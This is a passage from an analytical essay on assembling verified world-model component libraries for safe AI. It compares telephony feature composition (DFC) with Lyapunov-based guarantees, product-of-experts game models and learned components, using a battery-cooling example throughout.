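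For systems that change continuously, Capucci and Myers use Lyapunov functions, which measure a system's distance from equilibrium and shrink as it settles. Wiring systems together can use up some of this tendency to settle, and they call the amount used up the slack. Slack adds up as engineers join more systems, and the whole stays stable only if some of the tendency is left. In a simplified version of the battery, the heat feedback uses 6 of the 10 watts per kelvin that the cooling removes, or 60%. The remaining 40% explains the answer of 25 kelvin, which is 10 kelvin divided by 0.4. With the weaker cooling, the feedback uses 120%, so the battery is unstable.

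This is the strongest guarantee among the published approaches described here, but it also requires the most work from authors, who have to state and prove a promise for every component. So far the results cover staying in a safe state and settling into a stable one. Capucci and Myers leave more general requirements about behaviour over time, and practical software, to later work.

### Learned experts that vote by multiplying

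Other researchers have AI systems write the components. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, learn models of video games from less than a minute of play. A language model writes hundreds of small Python programs, which they call experts. One might encode the rule that touching a skull kills the player, and another that pressing left moves the player left at a certain speed. The combined prediction for the next observation o is

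p(o) ∝ p₁(o)^θ₁ × p₂(o)^θ₂ × …

Here pᵢ is the probability that expert i gives to o, and the weight θᵢ reflects how much to trust that expert. The method adds a little noise to each expert so that none gives any outcome zero probability. Suppose one expert predicts that the player moves left at speed 2 and another predicts that a wall stops the player.

| | Speed −2 | Speed 0 | Speed +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
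| Pressing left moves the player | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Walls stop the player | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Combined, both weights 1 | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| Combined, wall expert has weight 2 | 11% | 88% | 1% |

The weights act as priorities. A program fits them to the recorded play, then discards experts with very low weights. The experts don't need to be ordered, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. An expert whose condition doesn't hold gives every outcome the same probability, so it doesn't affect the combined prediction. This is very close to transparency in DFC.

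The product always gives a valid set of probabilities, but it can be inaccurate even when each expert is accurate. If two people independently submit the rule about pressing left, it counts twice, as though its weight were 2. The program has to refit the weights on data from the whole game, so adding a component can change the influence of every other one.

The method also predicts each attribute of each object separately. If a ball goes either up and left or down and right with equal probability, separate predictions assign a 25% probability to up and right, which never happens. Piriyakulkij and colleagues partly correct such errors with learned hard constraints, which rule out physically impossible scenes.

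The PoE-World models were tested in two Atari games and in altered versions with rearranged objects. With a planning program, PoE-World scored −12.3 in Pong, where the worst possible score is −21. WorldCoder, an earlier method that writes one large program, scored −17.0. PoE-World was the only method to reach the key in Montezuma's Revenge. A standard learning algorithm with no world model failed to reach it even after 20 million steps, but scored 17.0 in Pong, far better than PoE-World.

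In Montezuma's Revenge, the model predicted 76% of the moving objects' attributes correctly on random frames, but only 31% of frames entirely correctly. The second figure is lower because errors accumulate. For example, four independent attributes that are each right 76% of the time are all right only a third of the time. Removing the hard constraints lowered whole-frame accuracy only from 31% to 30%, but cut the planner's successes from five in nine attempts to two. Reporting only average accuracy in a component library would have hidden this difference in planning success.

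The results come from two games, and the researchers had to repair the object detector by hand for both. The results show that many small learned programs can work together, but they do not provide the bound on the probability of a bad prediction that a verifier would need.

### DFC's rules applied to a library

None of the world-model work above adopts DFC's rules. The translation in this subsection is original analysis, and nobody has tested it on a working library.

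**Private data.** In DFC, only a feature's own boxes can use its operational data. A library can enforce the same rule on its components' programs, so that one author's mistake can't corrupt another's variables. For a similar reason, Piriyakulkij and colleagues let every expert read the history of observations instead of a shared hidden state, which would have made the experts depend on one another. The rule doesn't work for facts about the world, such as a room's temperature, which don't belong to any one component and have to be shared and visible. If the heat model privately assumes a room at 20 °C and the cooling model assumes 30 °C, 25 kelvin of warming means 45 °C in one and 55 °C in the other.

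**Transparency.** A DFC box with nothing to do copies every signal unchanged. It would be dangerous for a world-model component to drop out in the same way when conditions leave the range in which its author tested it, because an idle feature does nothing, whereas a battery still gives off heat at untested temperatures. Outside its range, a component should instead warn that anything physically possible might happen. The verifier could then prove little, which is the correct result. If the heat model's author had tested it up to 40 kelvin, a second pass with the weak cooling would reach 44 and trigger this warning, although the first pass would not.

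**Declared channels.** DFC boxes can affect one another's signalling only through internal calls. A library can apply a similar rule by requiring every component to list each quantity it reads or changes, with units and reference points, and having the assembler reject mismatches. Modelica's connectors already do much of this. The rule can cover all interactions between components in the software, but only some of the interactions in the world, because an author can leave out an effect without knowing that it exists.

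**Precedence.** Precedence between boxes determines which one receives a signal first. It can't determine the battery's temperature, because heat and warming depend on each other. Running the cooling model first gives a warming of zero because it has received no heat yet, and running the heat model first is also wrong because the heat depends on the warming. Order works when one component's output affects another without feedback. It also helps when two components describe the same thing. For instance, the assembler can use a precise heat model within its tested range and a rougher, more conservative one beyond it.

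Models that predict the same variable may not need an order if each guarantees a range. If one guarantees a value between 200 and 260 watts and another between 240 and 300, the assembler can keep the overlap, 240 to 260. The result is the same in any order, and submitting a model twice changes nothing, unlike in a product of experts. If the ranges don't overlap, the assembler has detected that at least one model is wrong.

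**The abstraction order.** In Zave's rules for addresses, a source feature may replace an address only with a more abstract one. The corresponding rule for world models is that an engineer may replace a component only with one that allows everything the original allows, and perhaps more. A safety proof for the simpler model then also holds for the detailed one. Capucci and Myers prove a rule of this kind, in which a certificate for a simplified system transfers to the original.

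Each replacement can lose precision. Suppose an engineer replaces the exact heat model with "100 watts plus 6 to 7 watts per kelvin". With the stronger cooling, the worst case is 100/(10 − 7), or about 33 kelvin, so a limit of 35 is still provable but a limit of 30 isn't. A vaguer model that allowed up to 10 watts per kelvin would make every limit unprovable, although the real battery settles at 25 kelvin. The rule also doesn't establish whether the most detailed model is right. Zave could define which addresses were more abstract, but only measurement can show that a model allows everything a real battery does.

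**A separate assembler.** In DFC, the router chooses each box's neighbours. Libkind and Myers make the same separation by treating the wiring as a separate object, and it carries over well to world models. Ammann's plan for a database that can require a proof with each new entry would suit such an assembler. But DFC's router has no access to the features' data, and an assembler with the same limit might run the battery's two models once and stop. It needs either the models' equations or promises like those of Capucci and Myers. The promises are better where suppliers keep their designs secret, if someone trustworthy has checked them.

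### Components without specifications

Guarantees are hard to get for learned components. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, argue that people use machine learning precisely when they can't write a specification, and that composition depends on having one. They describe an image-captioning system made of three learned models. One detects objects, another writes sentences containing the detected words, and a third picks the best sentence.

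Given a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the system produced a caption that mentioned a computer, although the picture showed a keyboard but no computer. When researchers replaced the detector's output with a perfect list of the objects, the caption got worse because it now included a person who wasn't there. The sentence model probably scored glasses as more plausible on a person than on a teddy bear. Correcting one part of a tax program can at most expose an error that was already in another part. In the captioning system, nobody could say which part was at fault, because no specification defines a good sentence.

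Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the problem, which they call "compositional verification without compositional specifications". They point to methods by Seshia and colleagues that divide a system automatically and infer the guarantees needed between its parts. They also suggest specifying the whole system when its parts are hard to specify. For example, engineers don't need to define what a pedestrian looks like to state that a car must not hit anyone. Another option is to replace a neural network with ordinary code that a verifier can analyse.

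These replies work better for a single system than for a library. A specification for a whole car doesn't state what its pedestrian detector guarantees when another manufacturer buys the detector, and a guarantee inferred for one assembly may not hold in another.

The objection is weaker for physical components than for captions, because a thermometer can show whether a heat model was right, while people can disagree about whether a caption is good. A library could therefore publish measured errors as partial specifications. Kästner and colleagues themselves recommend partial specifications over none, and they point out that ordinary software rarely has complete ones either.

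But measured errors apply only to the conditions of the measurements, and joining components changes those conditions. Suppose a learned heat model has an error below 5 watts in 99% of tests on well-cooled batteries. Once somebody joins it to the weak cooling system, the battery heats up to temperatures the tests never covered. The 99% figure is then little guide to the model's error, even though nobody has altered the model.

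### Effects that no interface declares

Kästner and colleagues also quote Jackson's remark that "the physical world has no compositionality", and describe a house with separate controllers for the heater, the ceiling fan and the windows. Warm air from the heater passes through the fan and out of the open window, so each device changes the effect of the others. To specify one controller's effect on the room temperature, an engineer would need to know the layout of the house and the behaviour of the other devices.

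Dalrymple and colleagues reply to a related objection, that the world is too complex to model. They argue that every strategy for safe AI relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. They add that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. The first argument is fair for assumptions that somebody has thought of, but an omitted effect doesn't appear in the model. The second shows at most that accurate models can exist, since an AI system's own model might be impossible to audit or to divide into reusable parts.

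A better reply is to leave room for effects the interface omits. Suppose the battery's neighbours might add as much as 50 watts of heat that no author has modelled. The worst case with the stronger cooling becomes 150/4 = 37.5 kelvin instead of 25. A limit of 40 is still provable, and the proof now holds for any undeclared heat within that allowance. Somebody still has to justify the 50 watts, and the allowance doesn't cover effects that reduce cooling, such as dust gradually blocking the fan.

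Ammann's plan also includes monitors that check, while the system runs, whether new observations agree with the model. The battery takes minutes to overheat, so a monitor would have time to switch on more cooling. Faster failures leave less time, and the backup has to work in conditions the model didn't predict.

### Did telephony work because engineers owned the network?

DFC is a doubtful precedent for libraries of world-model components because telephone engineers were building the medium through which their features interacted. If their success depended on this, DFC's guarantees should have held only where the engineers controlled that medium.

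Zave's address rules prevented endless forwarding only within one network, and telephones that contacted each other directly bypassed call screening.

Answer Confirm is one exception. It worked without any control over other companies' answering machines, but its designers had foreseen that a machine might pick up. Ownership seems to have mattered most for excluding interactions that nobody had foreseen, and excluding those is the reason for wanting a guarantee by construction.

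People who write a component library control the model but not the world it describes. Two boxes can't exchange signals if DFC provides no channel between them, but two real batteries may still heat each other even if the world model has no channel between them. Kästner and colleagues also caution that the default resolutions that worked in telephony and cars rely on knowledge of each domain and are hard to transfer.

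ARIA's move towards cybersecurity brings the programme closer to the telephone engineers' position, because people in that field design both the programs and the channels between them. But the medium can still have unintended channels. Dalrymple and colleagues mention attackers who broke into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

Engineers can sometimes gain the same control over physical equipment by building it to match the model. If a library's interface for batteries has no channel for heat from a neighbour, the builder can put an insulating wall between neighbouring batteries and measure how much heat still gets through. The proof must then allow for that much heat. This is practical for a battery store, but much less so for a hospital, a market or an epidemic.
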